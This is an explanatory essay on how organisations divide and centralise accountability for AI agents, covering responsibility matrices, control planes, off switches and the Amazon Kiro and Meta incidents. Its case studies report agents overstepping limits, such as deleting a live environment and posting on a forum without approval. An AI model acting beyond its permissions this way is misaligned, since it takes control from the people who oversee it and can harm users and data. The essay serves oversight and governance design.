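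In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), the chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, proposes a model for letting AI agents run parts of a large organisation's computer systems. A matrix divides responsibility for 14 activities among ten parties. An Intent Architect sets the agents' objectives and limits, a Policy Engineer turns the limits into rules that software can enforce, and a Policy Auditor checks the rules and how well they work. The other parties include the business owner and the chief information security officer. Each human role has a named deputy, which would help when somebody resigns.

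Goujon departs from the convention of a single accountable role in one row: when a new policy goes live, the Intent Architect and the Policy Auditor are both accountable, because both have to sign. Requiring two signatures prevents one careless or corrupt person from changing the rules alone. It is less useful for working out afterwards who was at fault, because each signatory can claim to have relied on the other. A company can avoid this by recording what each signatory vouches for. For example, the finance director might confirm that the business wants the payment agent to handle larger invoices, and the head of security might confirm that the payment system will still block unverified accounts.

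Two other features of the matrix are harder to defend. The business owner is accountable for only one of the 14 rows, the yearly decision to accept the remaining risk. Under that model, finance would be consulted about its agent's limits and then answer for the risks left by other people's decisions. Goujon also makes a software agent accountable for detecting deadlocks between other agents. If DeBardeleben is right that an agent has no stake in the consequences, the Intent Architect who supervises that agent should be accountable instead.

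Goujon arranges the roles into the "three lines" of risk management, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line runs the agents and writes their rules. The second assesses risk and checks the rules but has no authority to write them. The third is internal audit, which periodically checks the other two, including whether roles meant to be separate are actually separate. No one can therefore both write and audit the rules for the same agents.

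In the invented company, finance and IT are the first line because they run the payment agent. Security is harder to place because it issues the agent's credentials, which is first-line work, so it shouldn't be the only team that checks whether those credentials are too broad. PwC's Technology Risk Management Team, which advises on controls but does not build the system, fits the second line better. A smaller company could give the second-line role to whoever already checks its financial controls.

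Goujon also requires both signatures before extending what agents can do, but lets either signatory restrict them immediately and notify others afterwards. Entra similarly lets sponsors disable an agent but not re-enable it.

Goujon assumes that the five human roles would need about two full-time staff in an organisation with 500 system components. Under the model, three different people have to write and sign a policy, however small the organisation is. The model is a proposal that Goujon has not yet tested.

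### A matrix for the payment agent

The matrix below, for the payment agent, needs far fewer rows. It names one accountable person (A) for each of six decisions. The accounts payable manager, who runs the team that pays suppliers, reports to the finance director.

| Decision | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what the agent may pay and decide alone, and whether it resumes after a stop | Finance director | Accounts payable manager | Purchasing, IT, security |
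| Permissions: which systems and records it can reach or change | Head of security | Security staff | Finance, IT |
| Changes: when new instructions, tools or model versions go live | Head of IT | IT developers | Finance, security, the vendor |
| Monitoring: finding payments that look wrong | Accounts payable manager | Finance clerks, using IT's alerts | Purchasing, the warehouse |
| Stopping: making sure a stop works at any hour | Head of IT | The engineer on call | Nobody |
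| Repayment: paying the genuine supplier and trying to recover the money | Finance director | Finance clerks | The bank, lawyers |

The row for stopping the agent lists nobody to consult, because consulting people would delay the stop. Anyone in finance or security can tell the engineer on call to stop the agent, and the head of IT is accountable if the stop fails. Once IT has explained what went wrong, the finance director decides whether to restart the agent.

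If finance is responsible for an agent's purpose and security for its permissions, both could easily overlook its power to change a supplier's bank account. Finance might assume that security would refuse anything dangerous, and security might assume that finance had thought about fraud. To prevent this, the head of security should grant only powers that the finance director has approved in writing. If the director approved changes to bank accounts without requiring a phone call to confirm them, the director answers for a resulting fraudulent payment. If security granted the access without the director's approval, the head of security answers for it.

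In other versions of the same fraud, other people are responsible. If the payment system flagged the new account and no clerk looked at the alert, the accounts payable manager has to explain why. The reason may be that the system produces 300 alerts a day, in which case the manager should have told somebody. If the supplier phoned at nine and the agent was still paying invoices at noon, the head of IT answers for the payments made in between. Elish's moral crumple zones arise when the clerk who happened to be on duty is the only person with something to explain, and neither case would leave the clerk in that position.

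### Whether divided duties leave gaps

One objection to dividing responsibility is that everyone can do their job and the company can still lose money. Suppose the finance director lets the agent change a supplier's bank account provided that a clerk phones the supplier first, and security grants access on that basis. IT later installs a new version of the vendor's model and tests it on 100 old invoices, none of which involves a new account. The new version treats an email from the supplier as confirmation, changes the account without the phone call and pays a fraudster. The director had set a sensible condition, security had followed the director's approval, and IT had run a test.

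As Thompson suggests, a narrower question helps here. Nobody checked that the agent still waited for the phone call after the update. The head of IT should explain why the test left out a condition that finance had set, because the matrix makes that role accountable for changes going live. The row would be clearer if it required IT to retest all of finance's conditions after every update. The company can add that requirement once it has noticed the problem, but by then it has lost the money.

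No matrix will anticipate every decision. For example, purchasing might start accepting suppliers from a country where the bank's checks are weaker, without anyone thinking of this as a decision about the agent. Somebody therefore has to answer for the decisions the matrix leaves out, and for the matrix itself. PwC's use case owner has a duty of this kind, remaining accountable for the system's responsible use even though other teams build it and advise on its risks. This duty also resembles Thompson's proposal to appoint people to oversee how an organisation is set up.

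For the payment agent, this should be the finance director, for the same reasons that made finance the better single owner. This brings the two approaches closer, since the director speaks to the board and the supplier under both. With a matrix, however, the head of IT has to explain a stop that failed or an update that nobody tested properly, and cannot leave that to the director.

Dividing accountability can still weaken it. An executive who expects to take a sixth of the blame may be less careful than one who expects to take all of it, and four people explaining themselves to a board can make a simple failure sound complicated. Naming one person for each decision helps because whoever approved an untested update remains fully to blame for it, even if someone else also made a mistake. Charging the loss to finance's budget whatever the cause would also help, because the finance director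 would then have a reason to question IT closely before an update, not only after a fraud.

One named person would probably be enough for an agent that only drafts reminders to suppliers, since a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct. The matrix's six rows are worth filling in when an agent can move money or change records that other departments rely on. But the matrix covers only agents the company knows about, so it would miss a second agent that a purchasing manager builds to approve urgent orders and runs on a personal login.

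## The case for central monitoring and management

The company would find the purchasing manager's agent sooner if somebody had the job of looking for agents in every department. Supporters of central management would give that job to one team. Finance could still answer for payments and purchasing for orders, but the central team would list and monitor every agent and be able to stop any of them.

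The software for monitoring and managing agents centrally is usually called a control plane. It identifies and registers agents, limits what they can do, records their actions and can stop them, whichever team or vendor built them. Many supporters of control planes sell them or advice on building them, but some public bodies recommend similar arrangements. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other national cyber security agencies, advises organisations to check each request an agent makes at one central decision point. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of a technical standard for Australian public agencies, recommends a "control tower" that monitors and manages their agents.

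### Why departments might share one system

Suppose a vendor announces on a Friday afternoon that the latest version of its model sometimes ignores spending instructions. The company needs to know which of its agents use that version. If each department keeps its own list, or keeps none, IT has to call each one and may not reach the right people before they leave work. With a central register, IT can look it up in minutes.

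Investigations are also easier when every agent leaves the same kind of record. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents sharing a task such as approving payments, each handling a small part. When an error occurs, fragmented logs make it hard to work out which agent or design choice caused it, or who should answer for it.

Dividing responsibility among people makes shared records more useful. Under the matrix for the payment agent, the board might ask IT whether the stop worked and finance whether a clerk saw the alert. If each department kept its own records, the board would have to judge each department on evidence it had collected itself.

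*The accountability gap in autonomous AI* (Slocum, 2026) lists questions that auditors or customers may ask about a disputed transaction. Who authorised it from start to finish? What was the agent set up to do, and did it do only that? Did it lose its access once the transaction was over? Slocum argues that a company cannot answer these questions if it uses separate systems to identify users, issue credentials and store the rules. The article appears on the website of IBM, which sells products that combine these functions, but an auditor could reasonably ask the same questions of a company that is not an IBM customer.

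A shared system also saves each department from enforcing every rule itself. After the fraud, the invented company might decide that no software may pay a recently changed bank account until someone has phoned the supplier. Finance would add the rule to its own agent, but purchasing might not hear of it. If the platform enforced the rule, as Bain recommends, it would cover purchasing's agent too. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for a control plane, similarly argues that without shared controls, every application has to handle access, logging and audit evidence on its own.

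In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), two staff of Aurite AI, a control plane developer, compare an ungoverned agent with an equivalent one connected to their control plane. The governed version needed several times as much code. Most of the extra code was reusable, so they estimate that connecting a tenth agent would take a small fraction of the work needed for the first. A company with only one or two agents would save much less.

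The last reason is that some agents work across departments. If finance cuts off the payment agent's access to the payment system, the agent may still be able to edit purchasing's orders. Without a central way to stop the agent, somebody has to find each system's administrator and ask them to remove its access. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working in the systems where it still has access.

### Treating models as powerful insiders

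Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a broader argument for outside control in an October 2026 essay on X, which The Next Web reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). He wants companies to assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, and to treat it like a powerful insider, such as an employee with access to important systems. Like any capable insider, a model can make mistakes or be exploited by an attacker even if it isn't malicious.

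Companies already manage such people by confirming who they are, limiting what they can reach and logging what they do. Nadella wants equivalent controls for AI to sit outside the model, so that a company can buy intelligence from a supplier and keep authority over its use. He also wants an "emergency brake" that always lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.

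NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) expands on the essay's seven principles. A model should not be able to grant itself further permissions or override its safeguards. Its actions should leave evidence that people can read and that is hard to tamper with. Auditors should be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own account, which would have helped the developer in the Replit case.

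Nadella's essay supports putting controls outside the model, but that doesn't require one team to run them. Finance and purchasing could each have the power to stop their own agents. Comparing agents to insiders does favour some centralisation, since large companies usually manage staff logins in one place while each employee's manager answers for the work. Nadella's company, Microsoft, sells a control plane called Agent 365, so it would benefit if others took his advice.

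### The parts of a control plane

A full control plane combines agent identities, a register, permission checks, logs, spending limits and an off switch, though products and proposals use different names.

Developers who do not give an agent its own identity often let it use an employee's login. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that every later log will then show the agent's actions as the employee's. If the payment agent used a clerk's login, the records would attribute the fraudulent payment to the clerk.

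IMDA advises organisations to issue all agent identities from a central system that also tracks them and their permissions. The organisation can then see which agents it has, notice unusual ones and remove identities it no longer needs. Each identity should be unique and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If it is tied to a supervising agent, somebody still has to answer for that agent. IMDA also advises recording whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

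If the company runs five copies of the payment agent, each should have its own identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this so that investigators can tell which copy took an action.

The register lists and describes the agents. Bain would include agents still in development or on trial, and record each one's permissions, autonomy, owner, lifecycle stage and permitted models. Asking people to fill in a form is an unreliable way to keep the register up to date. BCG recommends registering agents automatically when they go live, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to compare the register periodically with the agents actually running and to deny access to any agent not listed. Microsoft (2025) says its version lets administrators quarantine unapproved agents, which hides them from users and stops them connecting to company systems. An agent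 that uses an employee's login is harder to detect, because it looks like the employee to other systems.

The permission check happens after the agent chooses an action and before the action takes effect. Most companies already have network controls that restrict which systems a program may contact. These can let the payment agent reach the payment system, but Oswal and Cadeddu note that they don't restrict which payments it may make. The permission check has to examine the supplier, the amount and the bank account.

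An organisation can make decisions about an agent's actions in one place and use its existing security tools to enforce them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for a company's network, login, device and data controls. Network controls can act in less than a millisecond, but they have no information about the agent's task or who it is working for. A central decision-maker with that information can set what they allow.

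With the check outside the agent, the agent also does not have to find the right rule. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of workplace agents, includes a scenario in which an agent might find the wrong one. On 19 October, an accounts payable supervisor asks an assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if the amount is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file the assistant is likely to open gives a limit of 100,000, but a separate notice lowered the limit to 50,000 from 15 October. The assistant should therefore register the payment and leave the approval to the finance manager. If the payment system itself applied the current limit, it would reject the supervisor's approval whichever file the assistant had read.

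Some control planes refuse any action that no rule allows. If the payment agent tried to issue a refund and nobody had written a rule about refunds, Oswal and Cadeddu's system would block the attempt and record its type. An operator could then decide whether to allow refunds. The system stores one entry per type of action, not per attempt, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise fill the database.

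Logs need to cover more than completed actions. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets a minimum of four things logs should show investigators: when the agent started, paused or finished; what it did; what it decided or passed to a person; and what that person did in response. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs and having a person review any request to delete a log.

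Spending limits apply both to the money an agent pays out and to the cost of running it. Companies usually pay for models by the token, a small unit of text, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without buying anything. BCG would keep each agent's token budget in the register, with alerts and automatic cut-offs. Bain would also set hard limits on how long an agent runs and how many tools it can use in a chain.

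In an experiment in *APEX* (2026), agents paid for online services, and spending limits reduced their total spending by 27.3%, or about $150. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded with the limits on, because the system blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. This shows that the limits controlled spending, but not that the blocked purchases were wasteful. If a company set its limits too low, the savings could come from failing to pay its suppliers.

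The off switch is most useful if the control plane checks it before every action. Agents in Oswal and Cadeddu's design hold credentials that expire within minutes, but a stopped agent's next request fails even if its credentials are still valid. The switch cannot reverse payments already made. Someone also has to know when to use it, and Bain observes that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, so alerts from the other parts have to tell people when something looks wrong. Some stops can be automatic. Microsoft's Entra documentation describes a ready-made rule that blocks sign-ins by agents that Microsoft's software rates as high-risk.

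According to Microsoft, an administrator of its system can restrict access to an agent across the whole organisation. But *Microsoft Agent 365* (Pentyala, 2026) reports that blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only whether people can use it in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Such an agent may still be available elsewhere, so a company should test what the "block" button does to each kind of agent it runs.

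### One payment through the control plane

Suppose the invented company has installed a control plane, and a genuine supplier sends an invoice for $8,400. Finance allows the payment agent to pay up to $20,000 at a time and $2.5 million a day, and only into accounts that a clerk has confirmed by phone. The agent matches the invoice to the order and the delivery record and decides to pay. It has no bank login of its own, so it sends the control plane a request with the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the invoice number.

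| Part | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The credential is genuine, current and belongs to the payment agent | The control plane refuses the request and alerts security |
| Register | The agent is listed as active and has an accountable owner | The control plane refuses the request and alerts the central team |
| Off switch | Nobody has stopped the agent | The control plane refuses this request and all later ones |
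| Permission check | Finance's rules allow this payment to this account | The payment waits for a person in finance |
| Spending limits | The payment fits within both limits, counting those already approved that day | The payment waits, and the accounts payable manager gets an alert |
| Log | The system has saved the decision and the reasons for it | The payment waits until the log is working |

If every check succeeds, the control plane gives the payment system an approval that works once and only for this payment, so a fault that repeats the request does not pay the supplier twice. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol, uses this method for an agent's $3,800 payment. The agent's ordinary login alone lets it review invoices and propose payments, but not send money. The system also sets aside part of the agent's monthly allowance, so that two payments approved at the same moment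 cannot both spend the same money.

The record shows which agent made the request, what it asked for, which version of finance's rules applied and what the control plane decided. The payment system adds whether the money was sent. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, a mathematical fingerprint links each decision to the one before it, so checking the chain reveals whether an old entry was later changed.

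Now suppose the agent requests a payment to the fraudster's account, which it added after reading the false email. The agent's identity is genuine, it is on the register and the amount is within both limits. The permission check finds no phone confirmation for the account, so the payment is held. A clerk phones the supplier on a number from an older record and learns that its bank details have not changed.

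*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing workplace agents, describes a similar case. An agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a registered vendor, but company policy requires further approval above $50,000. The agent's memory shows that the company has paid this vendor before, but a past payment does not count as approval. The system holds the payment and records who asked, what authority they had and which condition the payment failed. After a finance approver agrees, the same request succeeds, and the new record links to the earlier refusal.

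Approving an action should not give the agent lasting power. *Provable Authority* (2026), another proposed protocol, gives the example of an agent that may spend $5,000 at a time and prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. Two people must approve the payment, and the system also requires evidence that the payee and the destination account are genuine. Their approval covers only that payment, and the agent's limit stays at $5,000.

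The control plane stops the fraudulent payment only because finance has written a rule about new accounts. In the original case finance had no such rule, so the same software would have approved the payment and recorded it in detail. Investigators could still have used that record the next morning to see when the account changed and which agent changed it, and IT could have searched for other accounts changed in the same way.

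There is little evidence yet of how well such systems work in practice. Oswal and Cadeddu's system runs in a small number of private trials, and they report no measured outcomes. Sure's cases are illustrations, useful mainly for showing where each check would have to go.

### Three meanings of "central"

People who argue about central control often mean different things by it. They may mean that a central team can see every agent, writes rules that every agent must follow, or runs the agents day to day. An organisation can centralise one of these and leave the others with departments.

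In Microsoft's software, a person with the "AI Reader" role can view all the agents in the company's register but needs a different role to change their identities, according to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*. The invented company could give its auditors this role so that they could check whether every agent had an owner without being able to alter any.

For technical reasons, a company may also be able to see its agents before it can control them centrally. WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365, now generally available, expands capabilities and integrations*, a repost of a Microsoft announcement, describes a preview feature that lists agents running on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The ability to start, stop or delete those agents from the same place was due later, so a company using the preview would still have to go to Amazon's service to stop an agent running there.

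An organisation can set rules for agents centrally and let departments or vendors run the agents within them. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, describes doing this in a case study published by IMDA. It sorts agents into five levels by factors such as what they can do and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at higher levels may need testing and a review by the team that oversees the company's technical design. MSD will not enable the highest levels until a central gateway can enforce its rules while the agents run. The rules also cover agents that outside vendors build into their products and operate themselves. By default, MSD restricts these agents to the products they are built into.

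A company can write common rules without a complete list of its agents, but it will have trouble telling whether anyone follows them. Rule-setting therefore depends on visibility more than the reverse.

Under central operation, one team also launches the agents, updates them, deals with their alerts and restarts them after a fault. The invented company could have IT run every agent while each department wrote its own rules. Finance might then require a phone call before a supplier's bank account changed, while purchasing let its agent make the same change after an email. Even if IT ran both agents properly, someone could still get an account changed through purchasing without the phone call that finance requires.

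The case for central monitoring is stronger than the case for central operation. A central team does not need to know much about invoices to notice that the payment agent has sent twice its usual number of payments. But if it ran the agent, it would also face questions such as whether to pay a supplier whose delivery was two boxes short, which it would have to refer to finance or answer badly.

A central team can still have the power to stop an agent it does not run if the finance director keeps the decision to restart it, as in the matrix for the payment agent.

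### A drug company's move to central management

BCG describes a large biopharma company with hundreds of agents spread across several technology platforms and business units. Each platform had its own governance. Teams duplicated one another's work and followed inconsistent standards, and the company could not see clearly what its agents cost.

The head of enterprise architecture, whose team plans how the company's computer systems fit together, led a small group that designed a central control plane. The group chose tools that suited existing systems and drew up a 12-month plan to bring the company's main platforms under common management. Teams could keep building on the platforms they preferred. The plan was also meant to let them find and reuse one another's agents.

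The group started with what BCG calls golden paths. These are templates for new agents, already connected to the company's identity system, register and monitoring. A developer fills in a form, and an automated process sets up the template and the infrastructure it needs. The developer then adds the instructions specific to the job. At the invented company, a template for agents that handle money could include the block on unverified bank accounts, so the purchasing manager would get the block without knowing about the earlier fraud.

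The biopharma company first built templates for its most important platforms, whose teams had also been the most resistant to central governance, and involved their engineers in the design. That may have slowed the start, but BCG found adoption to be the hardest part of running a control plane. If teams dislike the control plane, the company may pay for a system that nobody uses.

According to BCG, the biggest source of friction in such a project is the lack of a central team with the authority to enforce standards on every platform. Without one, each platform's staff tend to write their own version of rules that all platforms should share. BCG therefore recommends a designated owner for the control plane. Fletcher similarly complains about process owners who have a title but no power over local units.

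BCG, which sells this kind of work, does not name the company. It reports no figures for incidents, costs or the number of agents registered before and after the change, so the case shows how one company organised the project but not how much safer it became.

BCG also claims that golden paths cut setup from weeks to a day and let teams deliver compliant agents roughly ten times faster, but it publishes no data to support the tenfold figure. Setup is only part of the work. If a team spends two weeks on setup and ten weeks building and testing, cutting setup to a day shortens the project from twelve weeks to a little over ten. That saving could still persuade a busy manager to use the template instead of building an agent on a personal login.

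### Who answers for the control plane

The team that runs a control plane can stop other departments' agents, change what those agents may do and see records of their work, so its mistakes can affect every department at once. The company needs to name somebody who answers for the control plane, just as it does for the payment agent.

A company that buys the software still has to decide who that is. Bain expects most companies to adopt a control plane from a large vendor and add their own rules. Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* divides the work of running Microsoft's product among four groups of administrators: one each for security threats, agent identities and data, plus the general Microsoft 365 administrators. Each group could do its part without anyone checking that the whole arrangement could stop a payment.

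At the invented company, the head of IT is the natural choice because they are already responsible for making sure a stop works. They would also answer for whether the register is up to date and whether the checks run. Finance and security would keep their duties in the matrix. But if finance had required a phone call and the control plane failed to enforce the rule, the head of IT would have to explain the fraudulent payment.

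The head of IT needs authority over other departments to do this job, and should be able to refuse unregistered agents and stop dangerous ones without their owners' prior consent. The head of IT should not be able to change finance's payment rules alone, because one person could then authorise an unusual payment and also control the record of who authorised it.

IT's own agents should follow the same rules as everyone else's. A control plane may use agents to move logs or update identities, and these agents often have wide access. Oswal and Cadeddu subject their own agents to the same permission checks, logging and off switch as their customers' agents. They acknowledge that this does not prove the controls are correct, since a faulty check is still faulty when its makers apply it to their own agents.

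They also describe how such a fault went unnoticed in a component that was supposed to verify their records. It checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported only the problems it found, so a disconnected checker looked the same as a working one that had found none. A head of IT who relied on the control plane's status page could have told the board in good faith that everything was fine.

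Somebody outside the central team therefore has to test its controls. Internal audit could request a small payment to an unverified account and see whether the system holds it, then ask the engineer on call to stop a test agent at two in the morning. Internal audit should also keep its own copies of the logs. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite their records and sign them again. An auditor with an earlier copy could show that somebody had changed them.

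## Whether a person can answer for an agent they cannot see or stop

At the invented company, the finance director answers for the payment agent but learns what it does mainly from reports that IT prepares, and can stop it only by phoning an engineer. Some people think this is good enough, provided everyone knows the director is the owner. Others think accountability means little unless the owner can see what the agent is doing and control it.

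*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme for agents that may work outside any one organisation's hierarchy. A person signs a digital credential that permits a particular agent to do something for a fixed period, and the credential establishes that person as the accountable owner. The scheme comes close to treating a named owner as enough for accountability, but the owner can still intervene by revoking the permission early if the agent misbehaves.

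Naming someone as accountable can help in practice even if they have little control at first. A director who knows the board will ask about an agent's bad payments has a reason to demand good records and a working off switch before the agent starts. If only people with control could be accountable, a manager could escape blame by never asking for control.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) presents the opposing argument, from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, that whoever is accountable must have both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. A head of IT who can stop the payment agent but doesn't know that it has changed a supplier's bank account would not meet this condition, and neither would a finance director who has spotted the change but cannot reach an engineer.

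The same paper warns that agents' unpredictability may make this standard increasingly unworkable, although regulators can still hold organisations responsible. Inside a company, unpredictability is a weak excuse because, as Thompson argues, a manager can be at fault without having foreseen the exact failure.

Different parties can also hold different powers over an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates an agent's authority to act for someone from the practical power to keep it running or shut it down. A customer might withdraw an agent's authority to act for them while the vendor keeps the agent running. According to the paper, accountability requires an identifiable owner who can actually shut the agent down.

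Answering for an agent doesn't require watching it all day, which would defeat the purpose of having one. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), people need to be able to intervene at the step that matters and repair the consequences afterwards. Without authority, independent judgement and a remedy, an agent's action is "only well documented". In the paper's audit of 63 publicly available artifacts related to agents, records of agents' actions were much easier to inspect than the points where a person could step in or the means of recovering from an error. The audit covers only public information, so some systems may have controls that their makers have not disclosed.

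### Amazon's deleted environment

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

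Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or if someone had made the change by hand.

Amazon accepts that an interruption occurred in December and that an AI tool was involved, but calls the tool's involvement a coincidence. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It has since required peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers rely on.

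Amazon and the newspaper disagree about the cause and seriousness of the interruption. Amazon says it was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper, and Amazon did not give another in its rebuttal.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving the coding tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But a spokesperson later said that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

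It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless a user configures it differently. If so, either somebody agreed to the deletion or somebody had already let Kiro act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests Kiro did not have to ask.

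### Meta's forum post

In March 2026 The Information drew on internal messages and an incident report to describe an incident at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's account, excerpted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

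The advice was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. For about two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

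Meta disputes how much the agent mattered. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a company spokesperson who said that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot, and that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

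However, posting on the forum was an action, and nobody had approved it. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report also mentioned other issues that had led to the breach, so even by Meta's account the employee's mistake was only part of the cause.

### Whom each view would hold accountable

The table sets out who did what in the two incidents.

| | Amazon, December 2025 | Meta, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
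| Who set the permissions? | Whoever configured the role, whom the reports do not identify | Whoever let the agent post on the forum, whom the reports do not identify |
| Who started the agent? | AWS engineers | The engineer who wanted help with the question |
| Who acted on its output? | Nobody, because Kiro made the change itself | The employee who had asked the question |
| Who could have stopped the harm? | The engineers, by checking the plan first, or a second reviewer if AWS had required one | The engineer, if the agent had asked before posting, or the employee, by testing the advice |

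Supporters of a single accountable owner would probably choose the manager of the team that runs Cost Explorer. Because Cost Explorer is software, there is little need to choose between a business owner and a technical owner. The manager would have to explain why an agent could delete part of a live service without a second person's approval. Bain's rule, which makes whoever authorised an action accountable for it, could point to the engineer instead, much as Amazon's statement does.

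A single owner is harder to choose in the Meta case. The head of the team that provides the in-house agent could answer for the unapproved post. Under Microsoft's idea of the agent boss, it would be the engineer who started the agent. But neither told the employee to follow the advice, and neither necessarily controlled the systems that held the data.

If the companies had divided accountability by decision, as in the matrix for the payment agent, several people would have to answer in each case. At Amazon, whoever configured the role would answer for its permissions, the manager for allowing changes without a second approval, and the engineers for letting Kiro go ahead. At Meta, the team that provides the agent would answer for the post, and the employee for using the advice without testing it. Whoever runs the data systems would have to explain how one employee's mistake could open them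 to so many people.

Supporters of central management would argue that if AWS had given Kiro its own identity instead of the engineer's permissions, a control plane could have held the deletion until somebody approved it. The head of the central team would answer for the lack of such a check, if the team had the authority to impose one.

A control plane could also have held back the Meta agent's post. Once the advice was on the forum, though, it was up to a person whether to act on it, and a system that checks only agents' requests would not have caught that person's action. Switching off the agent at that point would not have helped. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos of the AI safety company RAIDS AI points out that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access if a person trusted it.

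Divided accountability suits the Meta incident best, because no single person controlled the agent, the employee and the data systems. At Amazon, one manager could reasonably answer for the whole failure, but a company's board would still want to know who had configured the role.

### Whether blaming the user was fair

Amazon's phrase "user error" covers two mistakes, giving a role too many permissions and letting an agent use them without enough supervision. Different people may have made them, because the engineer who ran Kiro may have had no part in configuring the role.

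Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. The permissions were therefore part of the cause, but the agent may have been too. An engineer working by hand would have had to choose to delete a live system, and might have decided against it.

It is fair to ask the engineers why they didn't check Kiro's plan. But they were working with permissions that Amazon considers too broad, and nobody required them to get a second opinion. They may also have been under pressure to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking its adoption closely.

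AWS's advice to its own customers goes beyond blaming "user error". *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns against identifying only human errors without providing training or automation that could prevent them. Amazon followed this advice after the December incident by adding peer review and, according to The Decoder, staff training. Companies often add safeguards after a failure, so adding them does not amount to admitting that the old ones were inadequate. Still, an individual engineer could not have made peer review mandatory across AWS.

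Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, is much harsher in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Quinn argues that Amazon has cut staff, pushed the remaining employees to use AI and then blamed them for supervising it badly. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to protect the tool's reputation. But Quinn infers Amazon's priorities mostly from its public statements, which are weak evidence of what caused the interruption.

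The Meta employee deserves some of the blame for following a bot's advice on a sensitive system without testing it, but not for the agent's ability to post without approval, which the spokesperson's remark leaves out. If Meta's inquiry had ended with that remark, the employee would have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

In March 2026 Amazon gave a fuller explanation of a similar incident on its retail website. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but acknowledged that its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. The people who run those systems are therefore partly answerable too.

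Even this account is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal Amazon document, prepared for a meeting and seen by the Financial Times, that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

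### Named owners and unclear accountability

*Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), a survey report by Ivanti, which sells IT and security software, suggests that companies often name an owner without making accountability clear. Of the IT professionals surveyed, 85% said that every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said that accountability was actually clear. Ivanti surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in the US, the UK, France, Germany, Australia and Japan in February and March 2026, all at organisations with at least 500 employees.

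Among respondents, 85% said that every agent had a named owner, and 58% did not say that accountability was clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% of them were in both groups.

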